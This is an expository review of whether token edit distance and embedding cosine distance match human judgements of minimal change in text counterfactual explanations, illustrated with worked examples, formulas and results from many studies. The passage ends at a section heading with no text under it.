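# Do token and embedding distances match human judgements of minimal counterfactual change?

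## Minimal change in counterfactual explanations, and the argument against simple distances

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision by giving a changed version of the input for which the model would have decided differently. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. This is useful to her even though it tells her nothing about the inside of the model. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gives three uses for such explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it, and working out what to change to get a better one.

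Many changes to the input would reverse the refusal. Raising income to £45,000 would be enough. Raising it to £450,000 would presumably work too, as would raising it to £45,000 and also changing the job and address. Raising income to £45,000 alone is the best explanation because it leaves out changes that made no difference. A counterfactual explanation should therefore be minimal, changing the input as little as possible while still changing the output. Wachter and colleagues called this ideal the "closest possible world", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactual statements.

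A computer needs a measure of size to search for the smallest change. For text, this is usually edit distance or embedding distance. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Embedding distance is the distance between the lists of numbers a model uses to represent two texts. Both are quick to compute, but neither was originally meant to measure what people regard as a small change, and critics argue that they often disagree with human judgements.

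### Searching for the nearest input

Write *x* for the original input, *f* for the model, *y′* for the output that the applicant wants and *x′* for the changed input. Wachter and colleagues find *x′* by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalises outputs that differ from the target *y′*, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and *d* is the distance from the original. In practice, a program solves for *x′*, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to *y′*.

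The distance *d* defines what "minimal" means in this formula. For tables of numbers, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and then adding up the results. Suppose that gap is £10,000 for income and two years for time in the present job. Then a raise of £15,000 and three more years in the job count as equally large changes, 1.5 units each. Adding absolute differences also tends to give sparse solutions, which change only a few features and are easier to put into words.

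They offered this as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task, and their own experiment shows how much the choice of distance affects the result. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction, they searched for the closest values that would make the prediction average. With plain squared distances, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which no student has, and an exam score of 20.6. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, the search on the same model returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

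If inputs are plotted on a map by income and debt, a line separates refusals from approvals. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches its answer, and the nearest counterfactual lies just across it. In images, the counterfactual can be very close to the original, since a change to the pixels too faint to see may be enough to move a picture into another class. Wachter and colleagues noted that such adversarial perturbations, which researchers build to fool classifiers, are essentially counterfactuals. So an input can be extremely close by the chosen measure and still be useless to a person as an explanation.

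### Distances between texts

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A counterfactual explanation for text replaces, adds or removes some of these tokens, rather than raising or lowering a number such as income. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced an early system of this kind. In one of its examples, a model reads a letter to a woman called Ann and has to say how she will travel to a friend's home. The letter says she will be met at the train station, and the model answers "by train". The system rewrites the letter so that the meeting is at Ann's home, on foot, and the model's answer becomes "on foot". Ross and colleagues measured an edit's minimality as the edit distance in words divided by the number of words in the original.

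The alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes for a word, a sentence or an image, and training tends to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when they point the same way. One minus this number is the usual embedding distance.

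The difference between the two measures, and the trouble with both, is easiest to see on a single sentence from a hospital record.

- Original: "The pharmacist gave the patient 5 mg of the drug."
- R (replaced number): "The pharmacist gave the patient 50 mg of the drug."
- P (paraphrase): "The patient received five milligrams of the medicine from the pharmacist."

R differs from the original by one character in one of its ten words, but that change multiplies the dose by ten, which for some drugs is the difference between treatment and poisoning. P changes the verb, the word order, the noun for the drug and the spelling of the dose, but reports the same event. R is closer to the original by any count of changed words. The model that computes the vectors determines which is closer by embedding distance.

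"Small change" is ambiguous here even before a machine measures it. It could mean leaving the facts as they were, which only P does. It could also mean altering one thing and leaving the rest alone, and R is a good candidate for that because the pharmacist, the patient and the drug all stay the same.

### The argument and where it can fail

The case against simple distances runs as follows.

1. A counterfactual explanation should make a change that people count as minimal.
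2. Methods choose the change by means of a distance, usually an edit distance or an embedding distance.
3. That distance ranks changes differently from people.
4. So the changes that methods choose are often not the ones that people count as minimal.

Premise 2 accurately describes practice for text. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, cited Wachter and colleagues in treating closeness to the original as a key requirement, and scored it by edit distance. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, observed that high textual similarity is often taken as a sign of a "minimal" counterfactual, and they too used an edit distance over words. *TIGTEC* (2023), which describes a method for generating text counterfactuals, objects that edit distance ignores meaning and instead uses a cosine distance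 between embeddings in the search. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used both kinds of distance. They asked language models to edit a text to reverse the models' own verdicts on it, and stated the goal in a now common form: find the *x′* with the smallest *d*(*x*, *x′*) such that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Researchers also use simple distances to measure minimal change outside text. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) formalise Lewis's closest worlds by counting the features on which two cases differ. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) report that researchers assess minimality by closeness and by the number of changed features, and that the choice of distance affects the results.

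Premise 1 is easier to resist. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, point out that minimality has to be relative to some distance, and they specify theirs as a simple average of differences between rows of a table. Calling an edit minimal in this stipulated sense makes no claim about people, so the argument does not affect it. Kalyvas and colleagues similarly use minimality to mean keeping more of the original input, and they do not claim to have found the smallest possible edit. But the stipulated sense is often appealing because of the everyday one. Ross and colleagues defend small edits by arguing that human explanations pick out a few relevant causes and that smaller edits are easier to understand. This defence depends on how people explain things, so it matters whether people would agree that the edit is small.

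Wachter and colleagues would themselves have found premise 1 too strong. They wrote that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because relevance also depends on whether a person can change the variable and how likely the change is in the real world. For many cases, they recommended offering several counterfactuals, each close in a different way.

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also needs care, because a search returns only the nearest input that changes the output. A distance could misorder thousands of candidates and still rank the right one first. R and P compete only if both change the model's answer. Suppose a model that screens hospital records passes the original and flags R, because 50 mg is a dangerous dose. Suppose it also flags P, because it recognises doses only in digits and treats this one as missing. Both variants are then counterfactuals, and a search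 by edit distance returns R. A pharmacist who reads R will reasonably conclude that the model is sensitive to the dose. P is closer to the original in meaning and would have exposed the fault, so here the choice of distance determines what the pharmacist learns.

The numbered version also leaves out the premise that people share a stable ranking of changes. Without one, there is no standard for a distance to fail to match. The evidence that people share such a ranking is mixed. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked 15 language-processing researchers to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). For a headline about Kenya's Supreme Court and the same headline with "SC" for "Supreme Court", every rating fell between 4.5 and 5. For a man carrying a canoe with a dog and a dog carrying a man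 in a canoe, the ratings ran from 0 to 3.5. Like R, the canoe pair keeps nearly all the words but transforms the event, and the raters disagreed about how similar the two sentences were. Across the main collection of 14,951 Chinese sentence pairs, the ratings of four trained annotators stayed fairly close together (a standard deviation under 0.5 on the same scale) for about 60%. That is better agreement than it sounds, because the researchers had sought out pairs likely to cause disagreement.

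Agreement was much lower in *Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023), where crowd workers rated edited search queries on four qualities, including closeness in meaning to the original query. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the four qualities ranged from 0.08 to 0.22. So the unstated premise seems safe for clear cases but doubtful for many others. Where people disagree, their average rating is a poor basis for either rejecting or accepting a distance.

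### What experiments have asked people to judge

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure human judgement in different ways. They have asked people to rate whether two texts mean the same, rate whether an edit is minimal, make an edit themselves, judge whether an imagined alternative is plausible, or say whether an explanation satisfies them. Only the ratings of whether an edit is minimal measure minimality directly. The other tasks bear on it indirectly, and R and P would fare differently under each task.

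Sameness of meaning has the longest record, partly because researchers who build adversarial texts need to know whether their changes alter the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes between two passages preserved the meaning. They warned against simply asking how "similar" the passages are, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. Their example replaces "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's line about comparing someone to a summer's day. P should score high and R low on the question about meaning, but R might score fairly well on a question about similarity.

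Dycke and Gurevych (2025) asked people directly whether edits were minimal. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, they had a language model plant flaws in the reasoning of published papers, and three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of 92 altered versions. The checkers judged the edits minimal in 79.4% of them, with moderate agreement (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect). "Minimal" here meant that the edits changed only what bore on the paper's soundness and left everything else, such as its clarity and novelty, as it was, regardless of how many words changed. Across the full set, versions with planted flaws had an average edit distance of 579 from the originals, while versions with harmless changes, such as British for American spelling or passive for active sentences, averaged 771. Both figures vary enormously from paper to paper, so edit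 distance hardly separates flawed versions from harmless ones. By the checkers' standard, R is a minimal edit if the dose is what is being tested.

In other studies, people made the edits themselves. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowd workers rewrote film reviews to reverse their sentiment, with instructions to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues had people edit images that a classifier had got wrong, and found that they made larger edits than the algorithms did. Such edits are evidence of what people do when asked for a change, but weaker evidence of how the same people would rank changes made by others. They also depend on the instructions and on how much effort each person makes.

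Judging plausibility requires knowledge of the world. Whether the pharmacist might easily have given 50 mg depends on the drug, how the tablets come and how tired the pharmacist was, none of which appears in the sentence. This is a judgement about the imagined event, which differs from a judgement about the explanation, though people often use "plausible" for both. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) showed 167 participants explanations of decisions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They asked whether each explanation was plausible, satisfying, understandable and detailed enough, and whether the model's prediction was accurate, but not whether the change was small. The five ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into a single score, which suggests that "plausible", in that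 setting, meant something close to "good".

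## Edit distance: counting changed tokens

The usual edit distance is Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. Engineers used it to compare a message sent over a noisy line with the message received, and for that purpose its meaning was irrelevant. Each edit changes a single symbol, which may be a character, a word or a token.

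### Computing the distance

Write *D*(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the first *i* symbols of one text and the first *j* symbols of the other. Turning *i* symbols into nothing takes *i* deletions, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, and in the same way *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value follows from three that a program has already computed:

$$D(i,j)=\min\bigl\{\,c+D(i-1,j-1),\;\;1+D(i,j-1),\;\;1+D(i-1,j)\,\bigr\}$$

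Here *c* is 0 if the two current symbols are the same and 1 if they differ. The first option keeps or replaces a symbol, the second inserts one, and the third deletes one. The program fills in a table row by row, and the last entry is the distance between the full texts.

For the hospital sentence and R, counted in words, the answer is 1. P takes more work. This is the top left corner of its table, with the original running down the side, P running across the top, and capital letters ignored:

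| | (start) | the | patient | received | five | milligrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| pharmacist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| gave | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| patient | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The 3 in the bottom row means that turning "the pharmacist gave the patient" into "the patient" takes three deletions. The full table has ten words down and eleven across, and its last entry is 9. So the original is 1 edit from R and 9 edits from P.

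Oddly, the edits that give this minimum of 9 leave only two words in place, both of them "the". "Pharmacist", "patient" and "of" also appear in both sentences, but in a different order, and keeping any of them in place would raise the total.

A raw count is hard to compare across texts, so researchers usually normalise it. One common form, which Kalyvas and colleagues use under the name "closeness", is

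$$S(x,x')=1-\frac{D(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}$$

where |*x*| is the length of *x* in whatever symbols the distance counts. Identical texts score 1, and the lowest possible score is 0. R scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 and P scores 1 − 9/11 = 0.18.

Other researchers divide by the length of the original alone, so scores can fall below 0. If an edit replaces a ten-word sentence with 25 unrelated words, the formula above gives 0, while dividing by the original's length gives −1.5. The score also depends on which text is the original, so editing A into B can score differently from editing B into A. Published scores are comparable only if they were normalised in the same way, and often they were not.

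### What counts as one change

Papers also differ in the unit they count. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of whether models can find errors in scientific papers, counts words, while *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) counts characters. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), the unit is unclear, because Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues say that their normalised distance measures word edits but define it by single-character edits.

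This matters because a change of symbol can reverse a ranking. Take the instruction "Take 2 pills at 8 pm." and two edits of it:

- Synonym: "Take 2 tablets at 8 pm."
- New numbers: "Take 3 pills at 9 pm."

Replacing "pills" with "tablets" changes one word and the new numbers change two, so word-level edit distance puts the synonym closer to the original. Character-level edit distance reverses that order, because the synonym takes five character edits and the new numbers still take only two, even though they change both the dose and the time.

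Edit distance in model tokens depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the tokeniser keeps "tablets" whole, swapping in the synonym changes one token, just as it changes one word. If it cuts the word into "tab" and "lets", the distance is 2 and the two edits tie. Similarly, changing 100 to 999 gives a distance of 1 if the tokeniser keeps each number whole and 3 if it splits them into digits. Two researchers could therefore apply the same formula to the same sentences and disagree about which edit is smaller because they took their tokenisers from different models.

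The problem is worse across languages. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write counterfactuals in seven languages and compared them with a simpler method that writes the counterfactual in English and then translates it. For one small model, the translated counterfactuals had an average edit distance of 7.6 times the length of the original in German and 22.8 times in Chinese. The researchers attribute the large distances to translation, which rewrites far more than the label requires. But translation seems unlikely to explain why the Chinese figure is three times the German one, and some of the gap may come from how the program counts length in a script without spaces between words. The researchers concede in a footnote that Levenshtein distances are not comparable across languages because the scripts differ.

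Text length affects the normalised score even within one language. Adding "not" to a six-word sentence gives a score of 0.86, while adding it to a 200-word film review gives 0.995, although it may reverse the verdict of either text. An average over texts of different lengths is therefore a poor guide to how large the individual changes were.

Word-level Levenshtein distance handles word order with mixed results. *FLAWS* adopted it partly because order matters to meaning, which is a fair reason. "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" contain the same words, so a measure that ignored order would treat them as identical, while Levenshtein distance puts them 2 edits apart. But it has no operation for moving a phrase. To turn "Before lunch, take the tablet" into "Take the tablet before lunch", it must delete two words and insert them again, so this harmless rearrangement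 counts as 4 edits, twice as many as swapping the caller and the person called.

Finally, plain edit distance gives every substitution the same weight. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a weighted distance for a writing assistant, which gives factual corrections and rewrites of meaning more weight than surface changes. The paper tested it on records of people revising text that a model had suggested, using the time spent on each revision as a sign of effort. Plain Levenshtein distance, in characters, correlated with editing time at 0.59, and the weighted version at 0.69 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). The plain count did better than BERTScore, a similarity score built on embeddings, whose correlation was −0.47 (negative because more similar texts took less time). That is a respectable result for such a simple measure, but not a surprising one, since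 more keystrokes take more time. Editing time is also not the same as how large a change seems to a reader.

### Five edits to one sentence

The effect of weighting every edit equally is clearest when we compare several kinds of edit to the same sentence, here "The nurse must check two doses." Each score below is the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the longer sentence.

| Edit | New sentence | Distance | Score | Effect on meaning |
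|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The nurse must not check two doses. | 1 | 0.86 | A duty becomes a prohibition |
| Weaker verb | The nurse should check two doses. | 1 | 0.83 | A duty becomes advice |
| Quantity | The nurse must check ten doses. | 1 | 0.83 | Five times the work |
| Synonym | The nurse must inspect two doses. | 1 | 0.83 | Almost none |
| Passive | Two doses must be checked by the nurse. | 7 | 0.13 | Almost none |

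Four of the five sentences are a single edit from the original, so the measure cannot separate the harmless synonym from the edits that change what the nurse has to do. The negation even comes out slightly closer than the synonym, but only because inserting a word lengthens the sentence, so the one edit is divided by seven instead of six. The passive sentence is by far the most distant, although a hospital could use it in place of the original without anyone noticing. Counting characters instead of tokens does not help, because changing "two" to "ten" then takes 2 edits, while changing "check" to "inspect" takes 5.

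In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth altered yes/no questions in several ways and measured each change with a normalised word-level distance. Moving a word up or down a scale of strength, such as from "all" to "some", gave an average distance of 0.18. Replacing a key term with a synonym or a more general word gave 0.20. Keeping the question as it was and adding one or two supporting facts gave 1.26, about seven times the first average. Yet a reader might well say that adding a true background fact changes a question less than turning "all" into "some" does.

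Whether these results count against edit distance depends on what "small change" means. It fails on the simplest cases as a measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. It does better as a measure of whether an edit changed one thing and left the rest alone. The first three edits in the table each change a single point about the nurse's duty, and all three score as small. Edit distance still gives the wrong result for the passive sentence, which changes nothing of substance.

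Anyone can also check an edit distance by hand. A method that searches for a low edit distance is penalised for changing unrelated text, so when the model's answer changes, the cause must lie in the few words that differ. Those words are also easy to see. A pharmacist would notice the extra zero in R immediately, but she would have to compare both sentences in full to find what had changed in P, and she might then credit the new answer to the wrong difference.

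Some researchers use edit distance because it ignores meaning. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewords questions while keeping their meaning, to test whether a model answers consistently. A language model judges whether each rewording still asks the same thing. That verdict would be of little use if the service had barely changed the text, so the researchers also report edit distance to show that the wording changed. Over 313 pairs, edit distance had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the judge's same-meaning verdicts. The researchers call this "nearly orthogonal", but the relation is weak rather than absent. The verdicts also come from a single model, and the pairs were all meant to keep their meaning, so a wider mix of edits could give a different figure.

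A low distance doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, because a small edit may leave the classifier's prediction unchanged. On film reviews, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their own method, which prompts a language model for counterfactuals, with BAE, a program that attacks classifiers by swapping words. BAE had an average normalised distance of 0.04 and changed the classifier's prediction on 80% of reviews. The best-balanced version of their method, which used GPT-4, had a distance of 0.14 and changed the prediction on 97%. CheckList, another program in the comparison, had the lowest distance, 0.01, but changed the prediction on under 3%.

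### Testing whether an edit is minimal

Even if edit distance is the right measure, we usually cannot tell whether an edit is the smallest possible, because nobody can search every possible text. When an editor (a program that writes counterfactuals) changes eight words, four might have been enough. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, partly solved this problem by feeding the editor its own output.

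Suppose a classifier labels text A positive, and the editor changes A into B, which the classifier labels negative. If we then give B to the editor and ask for a positive text, it could return A, which is exactly as far from B as B is from A. If it instead returns a text C that is further from B than A is, it has missed a smaller edit. In the researchers' example, an editor turns a sentence praising a film into one calling it awful. When it edits that sentence back, it restores the praise but also adds a stray space, so the second edit is larger than necessary.

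They call the excess *inconsistency*. For an editor *f*, a text *x* and a distance *d*,

$$\mathrm{inc}(f,x)=\max\bigl(0,\;d(f(f(x)),f(x))-d(f(x),x)\bigr)$$

The process can continue for any number of steps, with the excess averaged over them. Since the researchers used Levenshtein distance in words, the result is roughly the average number of words the editor changed unnecessarily. The method requires a distance that is the same in both directions, so it works with a raw count but not with a count divided by the length of the original.

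One study tested three editing programs, MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, on 500 film reviews and a collection of newsgroup posts. MiCE uses the classifier to decide which words to replace. Polyjuice rewrites text without using the classifier, and TextFooler swaps influential words for near-synonyms.

| Editor | Reviews, 1 step | Reviews, 9 steps | Posts, 1 step | Posts, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
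| MiCE | 0.86 | 4.73 | 11.11 | 6.11 |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

MiCE was built to make minimal edits, but on newsgroup posts its edits exceeded a known smaller edit by 11 words on average at the first step. On reviews, the average excess rose from 0.86 words after one step to 5.95 after two. The researchers suggest that some of the original wording survives each edit and pushes the classifier towards its original label, which makes it easy to restore that label and hard to change it again. Polyjuice did poorly on reviews at first because 83% of its edits in the first two rounds deleted more than 70% of the text, and the average review shrank from 204 tokens to 29. Its later edits were more consistent because there was so little text left to change.

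A positive score shows that the editor missed a smaller edit, but a score of zero shows very little, because an editor that is equally wasteful in both directions also scores zero. TextFooler's scores are harder to interpret because it changed the verdict on only 62% of the reviews at the first step. Where it failed, A and B have the same label, so A is not a valid answer to the second request and can't serve as the known smaller edit. MiCE's score on the newsgroup posts is also hard to interpret. The posts fall into twenty classes and MiCE has to aim at one particular class, which the researchers think probably explains its high score there.

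The test also assumes that the distance reflects how large a change seems to readers. An editor could be perfectly consistent by inserting and removing the word "not", but the measure would not show whether readers consider that a small change.

### Edit distance in current research

Filandrianos and colleagues described word-level Levenshtein distance as the typical choice for text, and noted that different papers called it "minimality", "closeness" or "edit distance". It is still the usual choice in 2026. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers typically measure similarity by edit distance. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) calls the token-level version a standard metric and uses it to judge whether compressing a model (storing its numbers at lower precision) damages its explanations.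 In one case, the average distance of a model's counterfactuals rose from 0.37 to 0.57 of the original's length after compression, which the paper counts as a loss of quality.

That last paper, however, then measures similarity with embeddings, as does *iFlip* (2026), a method that repeatedly revises a counterfactual in response to feedback and scores minimality entirely by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. *TIGTEC* objects to edit distance but still uses the word-level version to report how much of a text changed, and uses embeddings to measure how far the meaning moved. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) measures how far reworded programming tasks are from the originals, using Levenshtein distance and seven other metrics.

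Researchers who still use edit distance are fairly open about its limits. Kalyvas and colleagues report two distances because, in their view, no single one can capture textual similarity. Hong and Roth write that edit distance and the rate of changed answers only approximate a counterfactual's quality, and that neither shows whether people can use an explanation to predict what a model will do.

The *MACRO* results show that counterfactuals can become less minimal by edit distance while becoming more minimal by embedding similarity, so it matters which measure a paper reports. The paper's training procedure ranks candidate counterfactuals partly by edit distance, but its main results measure minimality with embeddings to compare languages. For Chinese sentences and one of the models, the average edit distance rose from 0.46 of the original's length with the untrained method to 0.57 after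 training, while the average cosine similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.73.

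## Embedding distance: how far a sentence's vector moves

The paraphrase P is nine edits from the original hospital sentence, while R, with its tenfold overdose, is only one. Embedding distance should do better, because a model that has learned that "5 mg of the drug" and "five milligrams of the medicine" mean the same thing should give the original and P nearly the same vector, however many words differ. This is the main reason to prefer embeddings, and a good one. But the distance must also put R further from the original than P, which is harder.

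### Cosine similarity in numbers

An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the embedding distance is 0.04. Length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so (6, 8), which is twice as long as *u* but points the same way, has a cosine similarity of 1 with *u*. The similarity is 0 for a vector at right angles to *u*, such as (−4, 3), and −1 for one that points the opposite way, such as (−3, −4).

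*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports cosine similarities between 0.6 and 1 for a sentence and its negation, far from −1. The scale also varies by model. For pairs of sentences that people had rated as almost unrelated, most of the models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while models in the e5 family gave 0.6 to 1. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

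### How a model makes a sentence vector

An encoder, the kind of model that produces embeddings, gives each token a vector and adjusts it using the surrounding tokens. It then combines these vectors into one, a step called pooling. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which describes a small embedding model, reports that averaging all the token vectors worked better than taking only the first, taking only the last, or taking a weighted average with learned weights.

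Averaging token vectors loses information, so different texts can in principle end up with the same vector. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), and so do two copies of (1, 1). *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) tests how often something like this happens, using 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. Encoders with contrastive training (described below) tended to be less affected than the models they were built from.

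Averaging also makes the effect of an edit depend on sentence length. If one token's vector changes and the rest don't, the average of a ten-token sentence moves by a tenth of that change, and the average of a forty-token sentence by a fortieth. In practice the other vectors shift a little too, because each depends on its neighbours, but a single "not" still usually moves the average less in a long sentence than in a short one.

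Contrastive training shows the encoder texts that belong together and texts that do not. *GRACE* (2025) sets out the usual formula. For a query *q*, a matching text *d*⁺ and several non-matching texts *d*⁻, training tries to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{\cos(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in cosine. Suppose τ is 0.1, the match has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and there is one non-matching text. If that text has a cosine of 0.2 with the query, the loss is about 0.002 and the example barely changes the encoder. If it has a cosine of 0.6, the loss is about 0.13, roughly fifty times larger, and training pushes the text away from the query.

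The choice of non-matching texts determines which distinctions the encoder learns. To save computation, developers commonly take these texts from the matches for other queries in the same batch. A question about storing vaccines is then compared with passages about football and tax law, which the encoder can rule out by topic alone. It never has to separate "keep the vaccine in the fridge" from the opposite instruction unless someone deliberately adds such pairs to the training data.

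Opposites are also close together before any contrastive training. Language models learn about words from their contexts, and Diera and Scherp (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* that "happy" and "sad" both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day". Synonyms share contexts too, so closeness alone is a poor way to tell synonyms from opposites. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) describe this problem in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, where they sorted 15 million Turkish words and phrases into groups of synonyms. Requiring a higher similarity often failed to keep opposites out of a group, so they trained a classifier to tell synonyms from opposites and from words that merely belong to the same category.

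### Negations, opposites and numbers

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, an encoder that represents each sentence by 1,024 numbers. The original sentence is 44 words long and says that additional funding may be available for certain university grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98, so the negated sentence is closer to the original.

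The example is slightly weaker evidence against embedding distance than it seems. "Very well" adds two words, while "not" adds only one. The original and the negated version can also both be true, since funding that may be available may also not be. But a person hoping for a grant would probably still call the negation the bigger change.

Cao compared a negation and a paraphrase of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The paraphrase was "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original. In eight of nine encoders, the negated headline was closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth both scored 0.95. The gap was widest in gte-base-en-v1.5, where the negation scored 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

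Cao then automatically negated sentences from a standard collection of pairs rated for similarity, and tested whether each original's embedding was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. When people had rated the pair as almost unrelated, the negation was closer 99% of the time, which is reasonable because it keeps the topic. The results for pairs rated above 0.8 are more worrying. Eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in only 77% of these cases on average, and the best of them, mxbai-embed-large-v1, did so in 84%.

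A harder test combined negation with opposites. Replacing a word with its opposite and adding "not" can preserve a sentence's meaning, and the encoder had to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates of this kind. Guessing gives 33%. Two older encoders scored 31% and 35%, and Cao's eight recent ones averaged 59%. Building an encoder on a large language model did not guarantee a high score. One such encoder, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%, but two others scored 59% and 55%.

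Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, broke the failures down by type of edit. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph and turns the result back into a sentence. It can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake", for example. The researchers kept only the altered sentences that a separate model classified, with high confidence, as contradicting the original. Two people checked 200 of these and found that the meaning had changed in almost every one. The study then tested whether each of 29 encoders placed a paraphrase closer to the original than it placed the altered sentence.

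| Type of edit | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "big" becomes "small" | 31.0% |
| Negation | "approve" becomes "disapprove" | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | The snake bites the tiger, then the reverse | 20.8% |
| Missing detail | The sentence no longer names the victim | 10.3% |
| More general word | "snake" becomes "animal" | 8.7% |

Oddly, the encoders were far better at detecting a change from "snake" to "animal" than one from "big snake" to "small snake", even though the first seems a much smaller change. The choice of sentences may partly explain this. Replacing a word with a more general one usually leaves a true sentence true, so only unusual cases contradict the original, such as "Penguins can't fly" becoming "Birds can't fly". These edits made up only 5% to 8% of the test.

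The edit in R changes a number, and the table has no row for that kind of edit. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders with questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as Alice owning 20% or 5%. The encoder passed if the question's vector was closer to the vector of the correct answer. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and the others 51%.

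That task requires comparing quantities, so a low score does not prove that the two answers have nearly the same vector. In a second, more direct experiment, Deng and colleagues took one sentence about a shareholding, filled in every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next. The cosines clustered close to 1, which is reasonable for 500 and 501 but not for 1 and 2, where the quantity doubles. When the researchers embedded the numbers without the sentence, the cosines no longer clustered this way, which suggests that the surrounding text had obscured the differences between numbers.

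Kersting and colleagues found something similar by changing the vector instead of the sentence. They took the SONAR vector of a sentence that gives a cost range of $7.7 to $87 million, added a little random noise, and converted the result back into text. They did this ten times. The wording barely changed, but none of the ten sentences had the right range. Three gave $77 to $87 million and one gave $7,700 to $8,700. Some of the errors may come from the conversion to text, but sentences with very different amounts seem to lie very close together in SONAR's space. If so, R is probably very close to the original there too.

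### Separating wording from meaning

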